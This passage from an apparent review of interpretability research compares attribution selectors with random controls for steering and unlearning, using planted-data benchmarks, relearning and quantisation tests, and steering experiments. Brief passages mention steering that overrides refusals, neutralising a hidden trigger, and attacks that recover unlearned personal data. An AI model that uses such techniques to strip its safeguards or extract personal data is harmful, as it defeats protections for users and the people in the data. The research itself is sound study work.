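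One random set is not enough. With scores ranging from −0.34 to 0.84, Kadir and Sonntag could have made the same selected heads look excellent or useless by reporting a single draw. They criticise Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, for doing so. In that study, answers about comic strips followed the panel that the selected heads were looking at 83.1 per cent of the time, while one set of random heads stayed at about 4 to 15 per cent over a wide range of strengths. Kadir and Sonntag used a different task and measure, so they have not shown that this large gap would disappear with more draws. They rank the selected set among $R$ random sets, and if $b$ of those do at least as well,

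$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With three random draws, the p-value cannot fall below 0.25. With 20 draws it can reach 0.048, and with 250 it can reach 0.004, so a result can remain significant after correcting for testing several selectors.

Which edit to use in the control depends on the claim. An engineer who plans to add a fixed vector should add fixed vectors to the random heads too, since the question is whether the selector helps with that method. Someone who claims that truthfulness is located in 16 heads has to give the random heads the best edit available. Otherwise, the random heads could do worse only because their vectors were poorly chosen.

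Even then, selected and random locations may score the same although one is easier to steer. Wang and Veitch's fitted edits nearly reached the best possible score at both, which left little room for the selected heads to do better. If one head has a gradient of length 3 and another has a gradient of length 1, an optimiser can get an effect of 3 from either, but the second needs an edit three times as large. Limiting the size of the edit, or measuring how large an edit each location needs, would show whether the selected heads are easier to steer.

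## Planted ground truth: experiments where the right location is known

Wang and Veitch could compare selected heads with random ones, but they could not check either set against a record of where the model computes truthfulness, because no such record exists. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue in *LACUNA* that using a trusted attribution method as the reference instead is circular, because a new method's score would measure only its agreement with the reference, which nobody has shown to be right. For example, if two methods both tend to select neurons with large activations, their top lists could overlap by 80 per cent even if neither list contains the neurons that store a given fact.

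Researchers can avoid this circularity by choosing the location first. They pick some weights at random, train only those weights on new information, and then test whether the attribution method finds them. They can also give the correct list of weights to an unlearning method, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model, and compare the result with that from a wrong list. The comparison shows how much even perfect localisation would help.

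### Finding planted sentences

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023) used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older text. For each sentence, Chang, Thomason and Jia took a fresh copy of the model, picked 1 per cent of its MLP neurons at random across all layers, and fine-tuned only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then used five methods to score every neuron. The table gives the percentage of the fine-tuned neurons that each method placed in its top 1 per cent.

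| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Deleting one neuron at a time | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Activation size | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Hard Concrete and Slimming are adapted pruning methods. Every method beat random choice. Each one selected the same share of neurons from every layer, so none could succeed just by favouring the right layers. Even the best methods missed at least half of the planted neurons at this cut-off.

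Deleting neurons one at a time measures each neuron's effect on the memorised sentence exactly, yet it found only 4.1 per cent of the planted neurons in GPT-2 XL. One likely reason is that planting changes a neuron's output weights from $v$ to $v+\Delta$, whereas deletion removes both $v$ and $\Delta$. If the change $\Delta$ in a planted neuron adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word, and an untouched neuron already adds 3, a deletion test ranks the untouched neuron first. That ranking correctly measures what the model uses to produce the sentence, even though it doesn't locate the new information. Low recall in a planted test therefore doesn't prove that a score is unfaithful.

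Chang and colleagues also tested passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training, whose true location is unknown. They deleted the selected neurons by setting them to zero, then checked whether the model forgot the passage. They chose deletion over an optimised edit because Hase and colleagues had found that an optimised edit can succeed in the wrong place. Deleting the 0.5 per cent of neurons that Hard Concrete ranked highest in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 57.7 per cent of the passage's tokens on average. The same deletions also damaged other memorised passages, so none of the methods isolated the neurons for a single passage.

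### Unlearning in the right region and in a random one

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether the correct location helps with unlearning. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on 90 per cent of the questions. The resulting model had never seen the other 10 per cent, so it is the ideal outcome of unlearning them.
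2. They trained this model on the remaining questions while updating only a random 10 per cent of the MLP neurons' output weights.
3. They unlearned those questions again, either by updating the same neurons or by updating an equal number drawn from the rest of the model.

To measure how well a model remembers an answer $y$ to a question $x$, they used extraction strength,

$$\mathrm{ES}=1-\frac{1}{|y|}\min\{k:\ \text{given } x \text{ and } y_{<k},\ \text{the model completes } y\}$$

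where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $y_{<k}$ is the part before token $k$. The less of the answer a model needs to see before it can finish it, the higher the score. Good unlearning gives a low score on the questions to forget and a high score on the others. Because each run trades one against the other, Lee and colleagues blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area is better. These are the averages over five random choices of region:

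| Unlearning objective | Llama, right region | Llama, random region | OLMo, right region | OLMo, random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA: raise the loss on the answers | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO: make the answers less likely than before | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO: prefer "I don't know" | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU: scramble the model's activations | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

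The right region never led by more than 0.007, and it scored lower in four of the eight comparisons. The choice of objective, by contrast, changed the area by 0.2 on OLMo. None of the differences between regions was statistically significant. Five repetitions could miss a small benefit but would have revealed a large one. On a second dataset, of synthetic personal records, the right region scored 0.482 and the random one 0.473 (p = 0.44).

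Lee and colleagues also tried a more direct objective, in case these were too indirect to benefit from a good location because they depend mainly on the final answer. They trained each MLP block to give the same output as in the model that had never seen the questions. Updating the random region reproduced those outputs about as well as updating the right one.

They also tried three existing selectors on models that had learned TOFU with all their weights. One selects by activation size, MemFlex selects places where the gradients for forgetting and retaining differ, and WAGLE estimates each weight's contribution to forgetting. All three did worse than random choice on both models. The selectors may have pointed to the wrong places, but the planted experiment suggests that the right places would not have helped much either.

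### LACUNA: the right weights out of a billion

All of these measurements describe a model immediately after unlearning. If the update goes to a random region, the weights that learned the answers stay unchanged, so the information may still be recoverable. Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA to test this. They divided 1,200 profiles of synthetic people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the model's individual weights. During further training, a text about someone in a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. They excluded the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks from the planting. They used OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The task was to make each model forget three of the groups and retain the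 other three.

Three unlearning methods were not given the masks. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, lowers the probability of an answer, strongly while that probability is high and less as it falls. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits a few early-to-middle MLP blocks, and MemFlex updates only the modules it selects. The oracle, OracleGrad, was given the true mask for the three groups to forget and could change only what the mask covered. Its simple objective raises the loss on the data to forget and lowers it on the data to keep.

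The table shows results for making the model forget email addresses while keeping details of another type. The first two numeric columns give the percentage of answer tokens the model still got right, and the last gives the measure of location explained below.

| Model and method | To forget | To keep (reworded questions) | Change in MMLU (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 60.2 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
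| 1B, MemFlex | 36.8 | 96.3 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 17.7 | 93.7 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B, oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 67.6 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 9.8 | 99.2 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B, oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

SimNPO came close to the oracle at forgetting, and did better on phone numbers in the smaller model (1.7 per cent of tokens still right, against 6.3 for the oracle). But it lowered the larger model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points depending on the field, while the oracle never lowered a score by more than 1.5. MemFlex seems to match the oracle on the larger model, but it left the answers that should have been kept with a probability close to zero, compared with 99.9 per cent for the oracle.

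### What the AUC measures

To measure how well each unlearning method targeted the planted weights, Boglioni and colleagues scored every weight by how much the method had changed it, or by how far the change reversed what the weight had learned. They then calculated the AUC, called AUROC in Xie and Al-Moubayed's sentiment tests. Here it is the probability that a random weight inside the true mask scores higher than a random weight outside it, with a tie counting as half. They tried several scores and reported the most favourable one for each method, so SimNPO's 0.515 is, if anything, too high. SimNPO made the model forget the addresses while changing the planted weights hardly more than any others.

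The oracle's high AUC is expected, because its edits were confined to the mask. The AUC may fall short of 1 because some weights in the mask did not change. For example, if 83 per cent of them changed and the rest stayed exactly the same, the AUC would be $0.83+0.17/2=0.915$.

The low figures for AlphaEdit and MemFlex are weaker evidence against those methods than they appear to be. Because the masks are scattered over individual weights, every part of the network outside the excluded layers contains about the same share of masked weights. If a neuron has 4,096 output weights, around 614 will belong to the groups to forget, and nearly all such neurons will have between 570 and 660. A method that chooses whole neurons or layers therefore has almost no difference between them to detect. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the components each method could edit, and it was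 no better, but neither method was designed to pick out single weights. A fairer test would plant the data in whole heads and neurons, as they did in early trials, where the models memorised it about equally well.

SimNPO's figure has a different limitation, which is that it compares the sizes of the changes rather than their effects. Small changes to the planted weights could still have caused most of the forgetting. Restoring those weights to their earlier values and checking whether the model outputs the addresses again would show whether they did.

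### Recovering the forgotten data

For the recovery test, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on the details of other synthetic people, which it had memorised but which were in neither set. They then made 200 attempts to extract the data and counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the data, SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked the least.

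On the numerical fields, phone numbers and driver's licences, however, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the larger model, an isolated result that Boglioni and colleagues don't explain. For driver's licences, SimNPO and the oracle leaked the same profiles in one comparison, so some records may be hard to remove with any method.

They read the email result as evidence that precise unlearning erases information while imprecise unlearning only hides it. That may be right, but the design allows other explanations. They report no run confined to an equally large mask in the wrong location, which was the main comparison in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The oracle also differs from SimNPO in its objective, its training settings and its location, and it changes far fewer weights. Any of these differences could explain why it leaked less.

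The other difficulty is that the fine-tuning step retrains only the last two blocks, which are outside the masks, so the oracle could not have used them to suppress an answer. A method that can change those blocks might suppress the addresses there, and the attack would then directly undo its work. An edit to the wrong weights in the earlier layers would have the same protection as the oracle's. Testing the right mask and several wrong ones against an attack that retrains the whole model would separate the benefit of editing the correct weights from the benefit of editing weights that the current attack does not retrain.

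### When another place works better

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that the best place to remove a fact need not be where it is stored. They taught Qwen2.5-7B synthetic facts through either the model's own weights or a low-rank adapter (LoRA). An adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with $W+BA$. A localisation score then distinguished the two routes almost perfectly (AUROC 0.981).

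The experiment compared unlearning through the model's own weights with unlearning through an adapter for each of 36 facts. Both methods used NPO with the same data, the same number of steps and about six million trainable parameters. Each result was scored by how much the model forgot minus the damage to everything else. Unlearning through the adapter scored higher for 35 of the 36 facts. The better route for removing a fact was the one that had stored it in only 17 cases.

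Because the adapter won for 35 of the 36 facts, it was almost automatic that the storage route would match the winner about half the time, as it did for 17 facts. The facts came in 18 pairs, which suggests that half took each route. If so, there would have been exactly 18 matches had the adapter always won, and with one exception there had to be 17 or 19. No score that points to each route half the time could have done much better, however informative it was about anything else. The localisation score might still have predicted the size of the adapter's advantage, but the correlation was −0.23, which with 36 facts is compatible with zero.

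The two routes also may not have had equal chances. A rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers but can shift all 16.8 million entries of the matrix, although only in a restricted pattern. Training the same number of the model's own weights changes only 65,536 entries. The comparison therefore varies both the form of the edit and its location. It is good evidence that an engineer should try an adapter, but weak evidence that the storage site is a bad choice compared with other places where the same kind of edit is possible. Lee and colleagues' comparison is cleaner on that question because their two regions contained equal numbers of the same kind of weight.

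### Scoring the planned update

In place of a storage score, Qian and colleagues propose ranking components by the predicted effect of the update that the engineer is about to make. Let $u$ be the direction of that update, so that a small step changes the weights by $-\eta u$, and let $g_q$ be the gradient of a test loss $q$. If only group $g$ may change, the loss changes at a rate of

$$e_{g,q}=-\langle P_g\, g_q,\;P_g\,u\rangle$$

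where $P_g$ keeps only the weights in the group. This is the same kind of estimate as attribution patching, a gradient multiplied by a change, except that the change is the real edit and not a swap of activations. They calculate it for data to forget, data to keep, other behaviour to protect and neutral text, and combine the results into the Intervention Score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{forgetting}-\text{worst damage}}{\text{effect on neutral text}+\epsilon}$$

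The worst damage is the larger of the predicted harms to the data to keep and to the protected behaviour, or zero if the update harms neither. The effect on neutral text counts by its size, whatever its direction, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Three invented groups show how the score behaves:

| Group | Forgetting | Worst damage | Effect on neutral text | Score |
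|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.02 | 15 |

A storage score might well rank A first, since changing A affects the target most. The Intervention Score ranks B above A because changing B does nearly as much good and far less harm. But it ranks C highest because dividing by a small number inflates C's score, even though C contributes very little forgetting. An engineer who can change only a limited number of weights might prefer B.

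When combined with a step that revises the selection during training, the score beat ten other selectors in 19 of 20 comparisons on models that had learned TOFU facts. But it beat random choice by only 0.005 under NPO and 0.007 under SimNPO. Random choice beat seven of the other nine selectors under both objectives, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' result.

On LACUNA's larger model the selectors did make a difference. These are average outcomes for some of them, where higher is better within a column and the columns have different scales:

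| Selector | NPO | SimNPO | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Causal | 6.54 | 1.33 | 109.7 |
| MemFlex | 6.37 | 1.75 | 103.1 |
| WAGLE | 6.25 | 1.47 | 101.0 |
| FILA | 5.36 | 1.61 | 104.6 |
| Random | 5.11 | 1.04 | – |

Projected Causal ranked first of ten selectors under NPO but eighth under SimNPO, while FILA rose from eighth to second. Across these two objectives, the Intervention Score averaged 4.19, MemFlex 4.06 and random choice 3.07. The gap between the Intervention Score and MemFlex could be chance. Under gradient difference, the objective the oracle used, the Intervention Score did worse than five of eight rivals.

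This supports Qian and colleagues' thesis better than the adapter experiment does. The selectors all chose among MLP neurons' output weights, and LACUNA's masks give nearly every neuron the same share of planted weights. The selected sets therefore barely differed in their share of planted weights, yet they produced different outcomes, and the best set depended on the objective. On TOFU, the sets that the Intervention Score selected for NPO and SimNPO shared only about a quarter of their members. A faithful map of where the model stores a fact could not have predicted these differences, because it would be the same for both objectives.

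### Cancelling a fact and removing it

The findings are consistent if unlearning can either remove stored information or cancel it. Suppose the planted weights add 5 to the logit of somebody's phone number. An edit anywhere downstream can add −5, so that the model answers like one that never learned the number. This edit would score as highly on Lee and colleagues' measures as removing the original 5. But if later training weakens the cancelling edit by 40 per cent, the total becomes $5-3=2$ and the number may return. If the edit had removed the original 5, weakening other parts of the model would not have brought the number back.

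On this account, the choice of location can matter for lasting removal even if it makes little difference to the immediate result. The adapter in Qwen is an extreme case, because if the model's own weights hold a fact and the adapter suppresses it, anyone who detaches the adapter gets the fact back. Qian and colleagues measured forgetting at the end of training, so their results do not show that the adapter is a better location for lasting removal.

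Editing the right weights makes it possible to remove stored information but doesn't guarantee its removal. The usual objectives reward a model for no longer giving the answer, and an optimiser can achieve that by changing those weights to counteract the stored information instead of erasing it. So far, the oracle's low leakage of email addresses is the main evidence from planted data that location affects durability. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025), Guo and colleagues test the durability of edits to facts learned in ordinary training.

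### How natural the planted facts are

Researchers choose where a planted fact is stored, whereas ordinary training can change any weight that reduces the loss. Randomly chosen weights may be poorly suited to storing a fact. Boglioni and colleagues found that the models memorised too little when each group had only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights, and that even at 5 per cent they memorised less than models trained without masks. Lee and colleagues chose 10 per cent partly because the model then learned about as well as with all its weights, but they accept that their result may not apply to ordinary training.

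The artificial location could put some attribution methods at a disadvantage. Meng and colleagues' tracing, for example, looks for the places where a model normally recalls facts, but a random mask is chosen without regard to any such places. Still, some evidence suggests that planted tests are informative about natural memories. The five methods ranked in the same order on both of Chang and colleagues' tests. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, random choice was also competitive both when they planted the facts and when the model learned them with all its weights.

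A more serious difference is that planting separates information that a natural model might mix together. LACUNA puts the profiles to forget and the profiles to keep in different weights, so an edit confined to the right mask doesn't change the weights assigned to the profiles to keep. The details to forget, such as email addresses, are also always of a different type from the details to keep. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) measured how much separation matters in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia and, for a varying share of the training, let articles on biology update only one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer. The larger this share, the more the model's internal representations of biology differed from those of other subjects.

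Wybitul and colleagues then tried to make each model forget biology, using unlearning methods that weren't given its location. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about four times less of their other knowledge than the ordinary one under two methods, and 1.3 times less under a third. The researchers acknowledge that the training may have changed other properties too. But if separation is the cause, LACUNA's oracle benefits both from having the correct location and from that location containing little else. In an ordinarily trained model, even a perfect attribution would provide only the correct location.

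## Tests beyond the target behaviour: transfer, side effects and lasting change

Most experiments on selectors measure only the behaviour the engineer set out to change, and a poor selector can do well on that measure. An engineer also needs to know whether the change carries over to new kinds of question, what else it breaks, and whether it lasts. The refusal edits in the deletion audit removed much of Llama's ability at maths, and in LACUNA's recovery test, further training brought back email addresses that some models had seemed to forget. Better attribution might prevent such failures even if it does not improve the target score.

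### Editing where a model looks up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localisation helps if it finds the right stage of the computation. In their account of factual recall, early MLP blocks retrieve stored information about a subject, such as an athlete's sport, and later heads and MLP blocks extract the relevant fact and turn it into an answer.

To find the lookup stage in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, the researchers trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations. They selected the MLP blocks in the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest, roughly layers 2 to 8. CounterFact's answers do not fall into a few categories, so for those facts they used path patching, which changes what one component sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. They identified the components that directly affect the answer's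 logit, then selected the MLP blocks that affect the answer most through those components. Path patching is still an attribution method, but here it measures a block's effect on the extraction stage instead of its total effect on the output.

They then fine-tuned only the selected weights and compared the results with those from fine-tuning the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching or at random. In one test, the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player and keep its other facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning. Lower figures are better in the first two columns.

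| Weights updated | Original question | Multiple choice | Facts to keep | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

The edit guided by attribution patching looks perfect on the original question. But the model still chose "basketball" for 76.7 per cent of the players when the question was multiple-choice, so the edit had mostly blocked the answer to one form of the question. Updating the lookup MLPs did far better, but it beat updating the whole model by only 8.6 percentage points, so most of its lead over the two output-based selectors reflects their poor results.

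A harder test gives better evidence for the lookup stage. Guo and colleagues trained the model to give a wrong sport for each of 16 or 64 athletes. When the questions were put in multiple-choice form, the model gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often after lookup edits than after edits placed by other methods. When they instead changed every player of one sport to golf, all the methods did about equally well. The model could do that task by following a general rule such as "never answer basketball", without changing what it has stored about each player.

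### Why output-based scores favour the extraction stage

Suppose five lookup blocks each add 1 to the amount of "basketball" in an athlete's representation. Head A turns the total into a logit when the prompt ends with "plays the sport of", and head B does the same for multiple-choice questions. On the first kind of prompt, deleting head A lowers the logit by 5, while deleting any one lookup block lowers it by 1. An output-based score therefore correctly ranks head A first. But editing head A doesn't change the multiple-choice answer, because head B still receives the full 5. Removing the fact from the lookup blocks would change both answers.

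The selections in Gemma and Llama are consistent with this. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60 per cent of the parameters in the extraction MLPs and 9 per cent of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30 and 36 per cent respectively, and its tendency to select later layers varied between models.

The score in the example fails because it is faithful to only one question format. If there were ten formats, each using its own extraction head, a head's average effect would be 0.5, while a lookup block's would still be 1. An engineer could therefore try averaging an ordinary attribution over many question formats before turning to a separate account of the mechanism.

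### Relearning, probes and side effects

To test whether the edits last, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. One athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so any recovery should come from information left in the model. Retraining recovered up to 63 per cent of the forgotten information after edits placed by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after lookup edits. But updating the whole model, all the MLPs or even random components gave results close to those of the lookup edits. The experiment therefore shows that the places found by causal tracing were bad ones to edit, but it is only weak evidence that the lookup stage is an especially good one. The same test was uninformative on other tasks, such as CounterFact, where no model recovered more than 7 per cent.

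Guo and colleagues also probed the edited models. The probes could still recover the true sport almost perfectly from the early layers after edits placed by causal tracing or attribution patching, and recovered it least well after lookup edits. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because changing a late layer cannot alter the activations of the layers before it. They had also used probes of this kind to choose the lookup layers for the sports facts.

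The side effects differed little. MMLU scores in the basketball test ranged from 59.5 to 61.3 per cent. On CounterFact, models gave the new answer to questions about similar but unrelated facts slightly more often after other edits than after lookup edits. Testing these neighbouring facts is a more sensitive way to detect side effects than testing general knowledge. When Wybitul and colleagues made models forget biology, the models' knowledge of nearby subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, declined more than their knowledge of distant ones, partly because the material used to train the models to retain knowledge covered only distant subjects.

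### Forgetting after compression

An edit also has to last through quantisation, which makes a model smaller by rounding its weights to a few allowed values. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Forgetting That Sticks* that unlearning updates spread over all of Llama-3.1-8B change a typical weight by around 0.000002 at most. The smallest gap between neighbouring values in a common 4-bit format is about 0.00084, so rounding undoes most of the changes. Several methods that had made the model forget hazardous biology lost part of their effect this way.

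Their remedy confines the update to ten MLP blocks, chosen by attribution patching with integrated gradients, and then enlarges every smaller change to the size of that gap. The attribution would not have been enough without the enlargement, because by their calculation an update would have to be confined to less than 0.001 per cent of the weights to survive rounding, and theirs covers about 3.2 per cent. An engineer could apply the same enlargement to randomly chosen blocks.

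Sadhu and colleagues did compare their selection with a random one of equal size that produced the same amount of forgetting. They recalculated the attribution scores afterwards and measured how much they had changed:

$$\frac{\sum_e |s_e^{\text{before}}-s_e^{\text{after}}|}{\sum_e |s_e^{\text{before}}|}$$

where $s_e$ is the score of connection $e$. The result was 1.143 for the attributed blocks and 0.743 for the random ones. They interpret the difference as evidence of deeper erasure. But the same attribution method both chose the blocks and measured the outcome, so an error in it could affect both. A relearning attack on the two models would be an independent test.

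### Steering a concept or steering a letter

Steering can fail to transfer for a similar reason. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used NormBank, a dataset of social norms that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. For instance, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. They showed four models the options A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Their steering vector was the difference between the average activations for two labels.

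A vector from "taboo" to "expected" makes the model choose C, the letter for "expected", more often. The vector may have moved the model towards the concept or just towards the letter. To find out which, Gao and colleagues kept the vector fixed and changed what the letters meant. If A now means "expected", the vector should favour A if it carries the concept, and still favour C if it carries the letter.

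The table gives average changes in the log-likelihood difference (target answer minus starting answer), after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length.

| Meaning of A, B and C | Shift following the letter | Shift following the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
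| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The letter won under every new assignment. The second and third rows are the clearest, because there no label keeps its old letter.

The negative figures don't mean that the vectors carried nothing of the concept. Suppose steering raises the target's old letter by $\ell$ and lowers the starting label's old letter by $\ell$, and also does the same, by $c$, to the letters that now stand for the two concepts. When every label has moved, the shifts are

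$$\text{letter}=2\ell-c,\qquad \text{concept}=2c-\ell$$

A vector that carried only letters would give a concept shift of about −1.5 in those two rows. The measured shifts are higher, and solving the equations gives $\ell=1.89$ and $c=0.78$ for the second row, and $\ell=1.72$ and $c=0.38$ for the third. With these values, the original gain of $2\ell+2c$ would be 5.3 and 4.2, close to the measured 4.63. By this rough estimate, the letters produced 70 to 80 per cent of the apparent success.

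To find which part of each vector produced the letter effect, Gao and colleagues then computed the gradients of the differences between the letters' logits and split the vector into a part lying along the main gradient directions and a remainder. The first part had 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3 per cent of the letter effect, while the remainder kept 1 per cent. A vector built directly from the gradients had almost twice the letter effect of the original. An engineer who used the gradient of the answer's logit to choose a direction would therefore get an excellent score on the original test, mostly because the direction affects the letters. The score would be accurate but, as with the extraction heads, would measure too narrow an output.

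The pattern did not hold in every test. Steering selected heads by ITI's method gave the same result on NormBank in three models, but in Qwen the concept effect was larger than the letter effect on a test of logical inference. The concept effect was also larger on Social Chemistry 101, a set of moral judgements, under all five new assignments. However, that test used earlier layers in most of the models, and on NormBank the letter effect exceeded the concept effect only in later layers. Either the layer or the dataset could therefore explain the difference.

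They also tested published steering vectors for Llama 2 on open-ended questions, with language models scoring the answers from 0 to 10. The refusal vector had a large effect in multiple-choice tests but no clear effect on written answers (−0.13). The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but raised sycophancy in writing by 1.11 points. Comparing selectors in only one format could therefore lead to choosing the wrong one. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) adds tests of preserved abilities and of robustness under stress, and keeps the steering settings fixed throughout.

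### Does steering work better when it finds the model's own mechanism?

*Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, a 2026 ICLR conference paper, proposes that faithfulness matters for steering. According to the paper, steering methods that borrow strong training objectives from fine-tuning cause overfitting and unnatural text. Its method, Concept DAS, builds on distributed alignment search, the technique Makelov and colleagues examined, which fits a direction by swapping activations between prompts.

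Preference training keeps pushing the model towards a desired answer, up to any limit the objective sets. Concept DAS instead fits the swap so that the model's whole output distribution matches its distribution on a contrasting prompt. If the model starts its answer with "Sorry" 60 per cent of the time when it refuses, Concept DAS would aim for 60 per cent, not 100. Because the swapped values come from real prompts, the same direction can strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and researchers can use the data to guide how strongly they steer.

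On AxBench, Concept DAS does not always beat methods that only enforce a preference, as we would expect it to if effective steering required a faithful mechanism, although it may gain more from larger models. In two safety studies, it steered systematically while preserving general ability. One study overrode refusals, and the other neutralised a hidden trigger in a model's written reasoning. The paper concludes that Concept DAS and preference-based methods complement each other.

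These results support the claim that gentler training can limit side effects, but they do not show that faithfulness is the reason. Distributed alignment search can find dormant pathways, so the direction it finds may not be one the model normally uses. Matching a natural distribution could also protect the model's other abilities wherever the edit is made. Training the same intervention with each objective, and repeating this at randomly chosen locations, would separate the effect of the objective from that of the mechanism.

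### When a person judges what attribution finds

Attribution has a clearer role in SHIFT, a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

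Marks and colleagues estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy, using a version of integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. This gave 67 features. A person then looked at the text that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. They set those features to zero. The table gives percentages on the balanced data. Gender accuracy should be near 50, and the worst group is the combination of gender and profession, out of four, with the lowest accuracy.

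| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Attribution alone could not have made this correction, because the original classifier did use gender, so a faithful score ranks gender features highly alongside profession features. The scores reduced a very large set of features to a list short enough to read, and the person supplied the information missing from the training data. SHIFT had the same average accuracy as a selection made with gender labels, and higher accuracy on the worst group.

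The retraining result is especially useful. In pruning, retraining can hide a bad selection, but here the classifier was retrained on the original biased data, in which gender still helped predict the label. Gender accuracy nevertheless fell slightly, to 52.0 per cent, so the remaining features evidently gave the classifier little gender information. The experiment lacks a control that deletes 55 of the 67 features at random, which would show how much the person's judgement added.

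*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the person with a language model and extended SHIFT to Gemma-2-2B. Its procedure already uses information about the unwanted signal to select the features, which leaves the judge less to do than in the original experiment, where the person had no such help. The correlation of 0.81 between its scores before and after the language model's filtering may therefore not mean that the judging step adds little. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), a person again does the judging, picking out the features related to gender after the method ranks SAE features by their estimated effect.

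### Eight practitioners with attribution and then steering

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers and watched them combine the two steps. Seven of the eight had never used steering. Each participant worked on two faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one, words written on a picture overrode its content. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one.

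The participants began with a list of SAE features ranked by activation times gradient, with descriptions and example images. Once they formed a hypothesis or stopped making progress, the researchers gave them a slider for each feature. A setting $m$ between −1 and 1 changed the activation $a$ to $a(1+m)$, so −1 removed the feature and 1 doubled it.

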